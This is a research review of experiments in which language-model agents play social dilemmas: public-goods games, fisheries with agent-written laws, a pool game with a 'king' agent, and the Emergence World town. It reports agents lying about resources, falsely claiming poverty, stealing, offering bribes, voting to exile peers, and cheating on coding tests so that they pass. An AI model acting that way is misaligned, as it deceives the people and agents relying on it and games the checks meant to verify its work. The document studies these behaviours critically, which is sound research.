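Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns. The four ordinary models became more cooperative over the rounds. The o1-mini agents reduced their contributions towards zero and left the group that had sanctions. The o3-mini agents at low and medium effort kept contributing about 10 tokens, whatever happened around them. The agents in the two single runs alternated between cooperating and defecting.

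One o1-mini agent joined the group without sanctions and reasoned that, because nothing there could enforce cooperation, contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. Llama agents more often argued that a large contribution would raise the project's earnings and encourage others.

People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, by 1.66 to 1. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, whereas each punishment token destroys four, so heavy punishment can leave a group worse off than free-riding does. At high effort, o3-mini's agents contributed nearly as much as GPT-4o's but averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

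### Do reasoning models free-ride?

The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* makes a broader claim than the table supports. The two o1 models free-rode heavily, but o3-mini at medium effort never did. All the reasoning models came from one company, and they differ from the ordinary models in other ways besides reasoning. o1-mini's free-riding also fell from 69% to 46% when the researchers reworded the game as a community project, though this was a single run.

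Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that newer models nearly always defected in social dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reasoned first. Gemini 3 Flash defected both with and without reasoning. GPT-4o, the one older model tested, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. But it free-rode about 80% of the time in the public-goods game, though it had never done so in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game.

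The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Tewolde and colleagues instructed each agent to maximise its own points, which in a dilemma played once means defecting. Their result shows that newer models given this goal defect with or without extended reasoning. It doesn't show what those models would do without a selfish goal.

Other evidence is mixed. Tewolde and colleagues cite another 2025 study, Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, as also finding reasoning models less cooperative. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four equal agents running on the reasoning model o3 preserved their pool in all five runs, while four running on o4-mini did so in two, the worst result of eleven models. Rehm found that extended reasoning helped groups survive in a shrinking fishery.

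o1-mini and o1-preview free-rode in the original game, but later work doesn't support a general rule that reasoning makes agents selfish. A better test would compare one current model with reasoning on and off, in the same game and with no goal in the prompt.

### Four mechanisms compared

If capable agents defect whenever it benefits them, a designer can try to change their incentives. Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms, none of which relies on the agents' goodwill. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0.

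- **Repetition** gives the agents a future together. After each round, there is an 80% chance of another with the same partner, and the prompt includes the last three rounds. Against a partner that never forgives, an agent that defects at once can expect 7 points in total, while one that keeps cooperating can expect 10.
- **Reputation** gives them information. Partners change every round, but each agent sees its new partner's recent record. A fuller version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners.
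- **Mediation** gives them a conditional commitment. An agent can hand its move to a mediator whose plan is public. The plan might be to cooperate if both agents delegate, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then safe, and it brings 2 if the partner delegates too.
- **A contract** gives them payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector must pay its partner 2, it keeps only 1 and the cooperator gets 2, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. This works like the fine on overuse, except that the victim receives the money.

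For mediation and contracts, the agents write the proposals themselves and choose one by approval voting. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms can support full cooperation as an equilibrium. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, the proof assumes that play is likely enough to continue. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't establish which outcome the agents will reach.

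Six models played four games in every combination of partners. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma; a three-player public-goods game; the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers can each gain by undercutting the other; and a trust game, in which an investor's partner may keep the returns. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
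|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts did best on average and were the only mechanism that largely solved the public-goods game. Repetition works less well in that game because retaliating against one player also hurts the third.

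Reputation worked surprisingly badly, and the fuller record made it work worse. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. No reputation system would work under these conditions, because a good record has to bring better treatment than no record.

The next table uses the same scale for each model's own payoff, averaged over its partners and the four games.

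| Mechanism | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 14% | 9% | 13% | 9% | −13% |
| Repetition | 62% | 59% | 63% | 65% | 54% | 50% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 38% | 33% | 28% | 20% | 40% | 34% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 27% | 28% | 15% | 9% | 32% | 26% |
| Mediation | 86% | 76% | 87% | 85% | 58% | 24% |
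| Contract | 56% | 83% | 106% | 114% | 78% | 45% |

A higher payoff doesn't always mean the model cooperated more. GPT-4o's payoff is below zero without a mechanism because it cooperated with partners that defected. Gemini's payoff exceeds 100% under contracts because payments from other agents can lift its income above what full cooperation would bring. GPT-4o often failed to delegate to a mediator, even when it had identified delegating as the best choice.

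Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users who gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Without a mechanism, the gain from cooperation fell from 7% to 2%. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, it rose to between 99% and 100%. In the large groups that Willis and colleagues studied, selfishness spread when agents copied successful strategies, so selection evidently favours whatever the rules reward. But none of Tewolde's games has more than three players, and no one has tested whether contracts would work among 64. Contracts and mediation, unlike repetition, also need a program that agents can't evade.

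### Laws that the agents write

Agents in *CoopEval* can design contracts only because the researchers made contracts available. Rehm's GovSim-SelfGovern, the fishery in which agents can starve, allows a much wider range of rules. After each catch, the five agents discuss what to do and may propose a law, written as a short Python program. The simulator tests the proposal on a copy of the world and returns faulty code for up to two repairs. The agents see a summary and a preview of the effects, then vote. A law that wins a majority runs in every later round.

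A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move fish between agents' savings and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the group. Rehm tested eight models, five runs each, in three regimes of scarcity.

| Regime | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Survived intact without laws | Survived intact with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 throughout | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
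| Duress | Falls to 65 | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The five agents need 35 units a round between them. Under abundance, they only have to avoid overfishing. Under duress, the early surplus exactly covers the later shortfall, so they must save from the start and waste nothing. Under fatal scarcity, the final catch of 28 is enough for only four.

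A group counts as "intact" if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if it exiled a member. This matters when comparing the remedies below.

The gain of 22.5 percentage points under abundance amounts to nine more successful runs out of 40. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time in a single comparison, but Rehm made six, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%. Five of the eight models did better with laws, and Mistral Small 4 did worse. Laws may help under abundance, but this is unproven, and they clearly failed under the two harsher regimes.

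### Who should leave the lake

The agents proposed laws that might have saved them but rarely passed those laws. They made 2,171 proposals across the three regimes. Catch limits passed 35% of the time and welfare measures 23%. Laws whose preview named someone for removal made up 17% of proposals, and only 1.6% of these passed.

Many of these bills would also have removed more agents than the final shortage required. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 bills that named victims would have removed at least two agents, although a full lake could feed four. The one that passed removed four agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. This was the only run with ordinary majority voting in which nobody starved.

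Rehm tried three changes under fatal scarcity, with 40 runs each:

| Change | Survived intact | How the groups succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | One run, by removing members |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | All 11 runs by removing members |
| A treasury of 100 units at the start | 27.5% | Ten runs with all five agents, one with a removal |
| One agent can enact laws alone | 15.0% | Every exile bill took effect |

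The treasury shows that agents don't always need to be persuaded to accept a sacrifice. Once the lake has shrunk, a well-managed group is short by 7 units a round, so the treasury's 100 units would last 14 rounds, longer than the game. With this reserve available, agents almost stopped proposing exile. But 29 of the 40 groups failed, because success required them both to stop overfishing and to pass a law to share out the reserve.

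Reasoning and the treasury had equal success rates, but in one case the group survived by expelling members and in the other it usually kept everyone. An operator who looked only at the success rate would miss this difference.

Rehm also took individual removal laws from the game and put them to agents in thousands of separate votes, changing one detail at a time. Without an added sentence about duty or self-interest, agents accepted their own removal in 4% of votes under abundance, 8% under duress and 34% under fatal scarcity. Under fatal scarcity, adding a sentence about duty to the community raised acceptance to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The duty sentence hardly changed agents' willingness to remove somebody else.

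Adding a note that removal required a documented violation, evidence and a warning cut support for removing a peer by 28 points, while a note that the peer would die cut it by only 10. Agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of the ballots in every version, so this answer barely helped predict how they would vote.

The format of the ballot had a large effect too. When the preview named an agent who would be removed at once, 8% of votes supported the law. When the same law would remove an agent only in a later round, so that the preview named nobody, 55% did. Two-thirds of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so oversight alone doesn't explain the higher support. Showing the agents the full code lowered support for both versions, but the gap between them stayed wide.

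These votes had no consequences, since no game followed them. They are good evidence that wording and timing affect a model's answer, but weaker evidence that the model has a stable willingness to sacrifice itself, because an agent that says yes after reading about its duty may only be doing what the prompt asks.

### A ruler who takes last

The agent that could enact laws alone had no special right to the fish. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent such a right, using the $120 pool from the fine example. Its four agents run on the same model for up to 12 months, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains after they have taken their shares. There are four versions:

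- **Equals:** all four choose at the same time, up to $30 each.
- **Boss:** three agents choose first. The boss sees what they took and then takes up to $30.
- **King:** the last agent can take everything that remains.
- **King with an announcement:** before the others choose, the king also tells them how much the pool holds, and may lie. They don't see the true figure.

The table averages the published results for all eleven models, each run five times on each version. Equality is GovSim's measure, applied to payoffs instead of catches.

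| Version | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals | 95% | 11.7 | 1.00 |
| Boss | 65% | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| King | 27% | 5.0 | 0.85 |
| King with an announcement | 13% | 3.7 | 0.71 |

Having a boss who moved last did some damage, even though the boss had the same limit as everyone else. A king, who differed from a boss only in having no limit, did more damage. GPT-5's groups survived every run under a boss and none under a king.

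Self-interest doesn't explain these collapses, because a king earns more over time by preserving the pool. In one GPT-4o run, the other agents took $12 each and left $84. A king who takes $15 of that earns 22.25, and the pool refills. A king who takes all $84 earns 28 once and then nothing, so the more restrained king is ahead by the second month. GPT-4o's king showed restraint until the final month, when it took about $75 because preserving the pool no longer had any benefit. GPT-4o-mini's kings took $73 on average in the first month, and none of their pools lasted into a third month.

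In separate questions, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, so it could do the calculation. The king's prompt may have encouraged short-sightedness, since it gives a formula for "Your Payoff This Month" and no goal for the year. The king was not always at fault. With Gemini-3.1-Flash, the other agents took more than their share every month, and the pool lasted only because the king held back.

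The word "king" seems to have had little effect. When neutral names such as "Agent D" replaced the titles, GPT-4o's groups still survived every run and GPT-4o-mini's still collapsed immediately. The other nine models were not tested with neutral names.

The announcement mainly affected how the resource was divided. Across the six models in the main analysis, average survival was 3.8 months with the announcement and 4.5 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the announcement clearly raised the king's share of what the others left behind, from 56% to 65%, and lowered equality from 0.89 to 0.79. Most kings understated the size of the pool, so the others took less and left more for the king. The unlimited right to take therefore explains most of the collapses, while control of information explains much of the extra inequality.

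Gemini-3.1-Flash, one of the five additional models, is an exception. Its groups survived every run under a plain king but none when the king could make announcements, and all five runs with announcements ended the same way after three months. The researchers had set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so these runs are closer to one observation than to five.

Kings played by the six main models gave a false figure in 108 of 115 months, but their prompt allowed false figures, and the other agents were warned in their prompt that the figure might not be true. The study has no version in which the king must announce the real amount, so we can't separate the effect of the lies from the effect of hiding the pool from everyone except the king.

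## Ten agents, four models and fifteen days: Emergence World

Most of the groups that faced fines, laws or kings ran on a single model and lasted no more than 15 rounds. Emergence World, a simulated town from the company Emergence AI, runs for 15 days, and one version mixes models from four companies. Akkil and colleagues built it because they think the behaviour that matters most for safety appears only over weeks. It runs for longer than Smallville and *Project Sid*, and unlike in those simulations, its agents can vote to create or delete agents.

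### What an agent needs to stay alive

The town has more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station, and its time and weather match New York's. Each of the ten agents has a role, such as risk researcher, resource strategist or conflict mediator. Agents can act only by calling tools from a set of more than 120. Many tools work only in certain places, and the program enforces this whatever the model writes.

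Each agent has three memories. The program logs events, actions and conversations, the agent writes its own summaries in a diary, and a separate record stores its relationships with the other agents and how much it trusts them.

An agent's energy falls constantly, and the prompt includes a warning in capitals that the agent will die if it reaches 0%. To recharge, an agent has to go home and spend compute credits, a finite resource that serves as the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask for a gift or steal up to 10 credits from an agent nearby.

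Any agent can propose a new rule, tool or resident, or the removal of an existing resident. A proposal passes when 70% of all agents support it (in a town of ten, the author and six others). A separate language-model agent, the Town Hall Administrator, then carries out the decision. This step failed in the mixed world, where the town hall marked a proposal to create an agent called Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival and published a welcome letter.

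The rules against crime exist only as text. The prompt describes physical violence as criminal, but it also lists punching as a way to raise "influence", one of four needs agents are supposed to keep up. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town from its published prompts and logs and found that influence had no effect in the original and that nothing happened when an agent reported a crime.

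### Five worlds that differ only in their models

Akkil and colleagues ran five worlds with ten agents each. In four of them, all ten agents used the same model, with one world each for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT agents. All five worlds had the same roles, rules, tools and starting credits.

The paper tracks eleven indicators, and the table gives those most closely related to survival, rules and resources. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and arsons. The totals come from Akkil and colleagues' blog post about the study.

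| World | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting | Articles added to the constitution | Gini coefficient of credits | Credits given away per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 55–85% in favour | 12 | 0.51 | 1.40 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes, near 55% in favour | 15 | 0.59 | 4.44 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | Few proposals | 0 | – | – |
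| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes | 0 | – | – |

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as rubber-stamping, and these agents may well be as agreeable as Smallville's. But the voting rule also inflates the approval rate. A proposal passed as soon as six agents besides its author supported it, so up to three opponents may never have voted. The 58 proposals received 332 votes, an average of fewer than six each.

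Fortune (2026) credited the mixed world with the most substantive debate, but that world's approval rate was close to 55%, the level below which Akkil and colleagues describe gridlock.

The table also understates inequality in the mixed world, because the Gini coefficient covers only survivors. Its maximum is 0.67 for three agents and 0.9 for ten. The mixed world's value of 0.59 means that one of the three survivors held roughly nine-tenths of the credits.

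### How two populations died out

Violence in the Grok world began within hours. An agent named Blackbox punched another, Anchor, who hit back immediately. About an hour later, Flora stole Anchor's credits. The agents committed 183 crimes in about four days, and by then all ten were dead.

An agent can die only by running out of energy or by being voted out. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude from the original logs that the deaths appear to come from lost energy, not from crime. Some agents died while they still had credits. In the Grok world, an agent called Mira held about 15 credits and kept announcing that it was dying and needed one credit, but it never recharged.

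All ten agents in the GPT-5-mini world died within seven days because they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. They committed almost no crimes. They made proposals but never voted on any.

Crime may have sped up the extinction in the Grok world. A theft can take the credits an agent needs to recharge, and a fire closes a building for four hours, which could keep an agent out of its home. But the Gemini world had almost four times as many crimes, and no agents died. The agents in both extinct worlds therefore seem to have died more because they were bad at staying alive than because cooperation broke down. In the rebuilt town, too, agents worked for credits and then stopped recharging, until Hyland-Wood and colleagues added an automatic recharge for any agent that could pay.

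### No crimes, but the most false claims of poverty

Each crime is a call to a particular tool, so crimes are easier to count than lies, which an agent can tell in any message. Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge all 70,489 logged actions, then compared everything it flagged as deception with the town's records, including the ledger of every credit transfer.

| World | Flagged as deception | False claims of having no credits | Other confirmed deception | Not deception | Impossible to check |
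|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a typical case, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent it one, although the ledger showed that it had credits to spend. The Claude world, where no agent stole credits, had the most confirmed attempts to get them by lying. Its other 11 flags, which Akkil and colleagues left out of the confirmed cases, came from declared experiments in which agents spread a false claim to see how the population would respond.

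The split may have arisen because the Claude agents followed written prohibitions closely. The tool descriptions for punching, stealing and arson all include a warning that the act is criminal. The published prompts contain no such warning about lying, and the paper is inconsistent on whether the rules forbade it.

The Claude world's lead is also smaller than it looks. The judge counted a claim once for every agent that received it, so the 29 flags came from only about six episodes. The Claude agents also had more time to make false claims. They made 18 in 15 days, or 1.2 a day, while the Grok agents made four in about four days, or one a day. The audit covered only what the judge flagged, so it would have missed any lie the judge overlooked. The judge may have been too lenient with the Gemini world, whose agents ran on a model from the same family as the judge.

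Checking the records also showed that the judge was unreliable. Only 12 of its 28 flags in the mixed world and 5 of its 16 in the Gemini world were correct. For example, it treated an agent's complaint that Anvil had stolen 5 credits and set a building on fire as a fabrication, although both accusations were true. Agents in a town with a lot of crime will make many true accusations that sound extreme, so a judge whose flags aren't checked can make the town look more dishonest than it is.

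Many corrupt offers also failed. Grok agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered five bribes, but across all five worlds only two vote deals and no bribes went through.

Even the records can't show what an agent believed. Akkil and colleagues count one agent's statements about Lux as misinformation because Lux didn't exist. But the town hall had marked the proposal to create Lux as implemented, so the agent may have been repeating what it thought was a fact. They also count Mira's pleas for one credit as deception, but Mira starved with 15 credits and may have been confused about how to use them.

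### Do agents behave like their neighbours?

Akkil and colleagues' most important claim is that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. They call this normative drift, and conclude that safety belongs to a whole population and not to a model alone. Their main evidence is the share of each model's actions that broke the rules:

| Model | World with only this model | Mixed world |
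|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok changes the most. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to a surrounding "low-violation majority", but when they praise the two Claude agents' research, they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority". Both descriptions have some basis. Crime was constant, but two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in this analysis, and the other eight agents committed very few.

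The roles differed too. In the mixed world, Grok ran only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. In its own world it ran all ten roles, including Anchor, whose role description recommends "physical confrontations". When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town with a newer Grok model, Anchor committed 90% of the crimes in one study and 86% in another. They also found that crime stopped when software blocked criminal actions, but punishing offenders afterwards didn't stop the main offender.

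Roles probably don't explain the whole drop. In the Grok world, the agent in the role of Kade, the risk researcher, broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions, so the violence wasn't confined to Anchor. The released logs should allow a fairer test, comparing the same three roles in both worlds. That test would still cover only three agents, and Blackbox committed nine of their ten violations in the mixed world.

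A lower rate wouldn't necessarily mean that Grok agents had adopted their neighbours' norms, either. Much of the violence in the Grok world was retaliation, so the rate could fall because peaceful neighbours are less likely to hit back and prolong a fight.

The evidence that Claude agents became worse is weaker. All three of their violations came from Kade, who threatened Flora on day 10 and then stole from it twice. Flora had already burned Kade's home and had twice burned the library. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude world, so we don't know whether Kade would have committed violations there after such an attack. Kade took 1,826 actions in that world. At the mixed world's rate, we would expect about 1.3 violations in that many actions, with about a one-in-four chance of none.

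The differences between agents running one model are larger than most of the differences that Akkil and colleagues attribute to neighbours. The three Gemini agents in the mixed world had the same neighbours, but their violation rates were 0.6%, 3.1% and 7.8%. Gemini's overall drop from 5.3% to 4.2% could easily be due to the roles its agents happened to have.

Early deaths distort the comparison further. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed world, while Horizon, a GPT-5-mini agent, took only about 200, judging by its violation rate. Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. According to the blog post, it levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which is a simpler explanation than the paper's suggestion that the population may have developed some restraint.

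The counts are uncertain. The blog post reports 352 crimes for the mixed world, while the breakdown by agent adds up to 237. That breakdown lists 28 arsons for Flora, but the paper's account of Flora's campaign gives 56. I trust the large contrasts between worlds more than any single number.

Repeated runs would help settle these questions. Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and found the same broad outcome every time, but they report figures for only one run per world. In the rebuilt town, three runs with identical rules ended with 2 to 7 agents alive and 0 to 33 crimes. Akkil and colleagues also chose cheaper models to limit costs, and warn that their results don't rank the companies' best models. Grok 4.1 Fast has since been retired. Akkil and colleagues' project page announces a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4, as well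 as another mixed world.

### Experiments that assign the neighbours

Smaller experiments can better isolate the effect of neighbours, because the researchers control what the neighbours do. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 420 teams, each made up of three copies of one model. Each agent had to write a short program that passed five tests. One test contradicted the instructions, so the agent could pass all five only by cheating. For example, the instructions might ask for the standard leap-year rule while a test required 1900 to be a leap year.

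A scripted fourth team member then did one of three things, chosen at random for each team:

| Message from the fourth member | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| It had cheated, and everyone does | 66.2% |
| None | 62.9% |
| It had left the test failing and reported the problem | 55.7% |

A single message therefore changed behaviour, and the honest example had the larger effect. Some agents also repeated the cheater's excuse. Of those that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal after hearing the excuse, compared with 3.4% when the fourth member was silent. But behaviour depended far more on the model than on the message. In the team's earlier work, the same seven models ranged from never cheating to always cheating, and in this experiment the messages affected only models without a firm tendency either way.

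Neighbours can have a stronger effect when agents see one another's choices round after round. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decide how many of 20 tokens to contribute to their group. Qwen agents contributed nothing when grouped only with each other. Qwen contributed 19 tokens on average when grouped with four agents from more cooperative models and an elected manager who could enforce contributions. The agents saw only anonymous labels, so Qwen was responding to what the others did, not to which models they were.

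Even without a manager, four Claude agents and one Qwen agent kept cooperation at 99.5% over 20 rounds. With two defectors and no manager, cooperation broke down. Curvo and colleagues found a similar limit in their mixed fishing groups.

These results make it plausible that peaceful neighbours restrained the Grok agents in Emergence World. But agents in a contribution game have one choice to copy, while those in the town had more than a hundred tools and different roles, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

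It is also hard to predict which model will influence which. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed equal numbers of three models, such as Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and gave each model its own label for the same thing. In the published trials with 24 agents, the whole group ended up using the largest model's label.

In a different test, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had seven open models classify texts, then showed each model the answer and explanation of another that disagreed. Size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness, and small models could be as persuasive as large ones. How far a model changed its answer depended more on the model itself than on the one it disagreed with, and confidence did little to prevent a change. Gemma-27B gave the same answer every time to 99.95% of the questions about sarcasm, yet it was the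 model most easily persuaded to change its answers.

Mixing models had no consistent effect either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 17–79% less easily influenced by other models than by a copy of itself, depending on the task, while Llama-70B was 13–27% more easily influenced. Tests that paired each model only with copies of itself would not have shown either difference.

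## Whether the behaviour is emergent

In Emergence World, Grok agents broke far fewer rules in the mixed town than in the all-Grok town. Their neighbours may have restrained them, but the Grok agents also had different roles there. Most group patterns in these experiments likewise have more than one possible explanation. A pattern is emergent if it arises from interaction and the researchers didn't write it into the prompts or the world's rules. A pattern may only seem emergent if the researchers unintentionally requested it in the prompt, the model reproduced it from its training text, or the measurement method created it.

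### A test for each explanation

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction produced the pattern | Cut the links between agents, for example by running each one alone | The pattern disappears |
| The prompt requested it | Remove the suspect sentence, then reverse it | The pattern weakens, then turns round |
| The model recalled it | Ask the model to identify the experiment, then change the game so that the familiar answer is wrong | The model still gives the familiar answer |
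| The measurement created it | Apply the same measure to agents that can't have influenced one another | The pattern appears there too |

A behaviour can have more than one explanation. In *Project Sid*, the researchers put tax rates in three influencers' prompts, and the agents' interactions then turned one of those rates into law. Smallville's agents were probably over-polite because of a general habit from training, not because they remembered a particular experiment. In Emergence World, a judge model's errors made some towns look more dishonest than they were.

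### A convention the models may have read about

The clearest dispute about recall concerns the naming game, in which a population settles on a shared word without any central authority. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend their experiment with this game in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. In one version, two agents each pick the letter F or J. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. The program keeps pairing agents at random, though each prompt describes a game with a single partner. Eventually almost all the agents pick the same letter.

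Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. First, after a match, the program cuts each agent's list of words down to the matching one, which makes further matches on that word more likely. Second, the models may already know how such games end. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, and most recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Fewer could predict the outcome for the whole group. Disguising the words probably wouldn't help, because a model can still recognise the structure. A completely new game would help, but researchers would then have to show that it captures something real about people.

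Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that knowing the game doesn't determine which word a population adopts. The models they questioned all described the game as being played against one opponent. If each pair had kept its first successful word, different pairs would have kept different words and the population would never have agreed on one. Small groups of agents committed to another word also overturned established conventions, and some populations of Llama 3.1 70B switched conventions without any such group.

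This is good evidence that interaction selected the word, although recall may explain why each agent repeats what worked. The evidence on bias is less clear. Populations favoured certain words even when the individual agents showed no preference in isolation, which Flint Ashery and colleagues attribute to interaction and accumulated memory. But a model could be neutral with an empty history and still favour one word once its prompt contains a mix of successes and failures. Researchers could test this by giving isolated agents invented histories in which both words had done equally well.

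### Measuring what the group adds

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a stricter criterion. They call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system's parts together carry information about an outcome that none of them carries alone. For example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and a light comes on if their choices differ. Knowing one agent's choice does not help us predict whether the light comes on, but knowing both lets us predict it with certainty.

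Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied this idea to a game in which ten agents each guess a number and the sum must match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If the target is 50 and everyone guesses 8, the sum is 80, which is too high. If everyone then drops to 3, the sum is 30, which is too low. The group can swing back and forth like this indefinitely unless some agents adjust more than others.

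One of Riedl's scores is

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up.

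To test whether the scores depend on coordination between agents, Riedl recalculated them on shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent made which guess. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which kept the pattern within each agent's guesses but broke their alignment with the other agents' guesses. If the score stays as high after shuffling, coordination can't be the reason for it.

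The measure can also give false signs of emergence when samples are small. In a short game, many combinations of guesses occur only once, so each seems to predict perfectly whatever followed it. Riedl warned of this risk and reduced it by sorting guesses into two groups and correcting the estimates.

Groups running on GPT-4.1 scored above zero even with a plain prompt, but their agents were poorly aligned with the goal. When Riedl gave the agents personalities and told them to think about what others might do, they took on stable, complementary roles. The prompt thus influenced how the agents coordinated, so a group can pass this test while doing what its prompt suggests.

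### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), the latest version of a 2025 proposal, sets out six conditions for simulations used to support claims about people. It also reports an audit of 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The last column of the table covers the 28 audited studies of public goods and common-pool resources.

| Principle | Requirement | Typical failure | Failed, all studies | Failed, shared resources |
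|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background or character | Identical copies of one model | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents actually do | A researcher tells one agent how ten imaginary peers voted | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they learn | Each agent rephrases a message and forgets it | 16.5% | 4.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't steer agents towards the result | An instruction to show a particular bias | 53.3% | 42.1% |
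| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment tests | A famous game that the model recognises | 62.3% | 89.5% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people | A comparison only with a mathematical model | 63.9% | 70.4% |

Of the studies, 91.1% failed at least one principle, and only 14 passed all six. The percentages exclude studies with too little published information to judge, so the team thinks the true failure rates are probably higher.

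The figure for minimal control is the least certain. Six language models judged the prompts, and a study failed if at least three of them found steering. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28% of the studies and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models agreed only moderately with human judges, partly because they often counted an assigned personality as steering.

To test for unawareness, the team gave six models the instructions from each study and asked them to infer its purpose. The models succeeded in 65.2% of cases. The team cites the 2025 Sugarscape experiment as an example of a set-up that models can easily recognise. But an agent that can identify an experiment when asked may not think about it while playing, so recognition alone doesn't show that recall caused the behaviour.

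### Five experiments rerun

The PIMMUR team reran five experiments to see whether breaking the principles had affected the results.

| Experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news among 30 agents | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents believing the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies among three agents | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading a list | "Balanced" groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
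| A message passed along 15 agents | Removed an instruction to be accurate | The meaning drifted faster |
| Following the majority | Agents talked with peers instead of reading a count of their answers | Agents gave in to the majority less often |
| Growth of a friendship network | Agents chose friends after talking, without seeing how many friends each had | A few agents still gathered a large share of the friendships |

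The fake-news result is the most convincing because the team changed only one instruction. A third of the agents believed the news even without that instruction, so the instruction caused only part of the effect.
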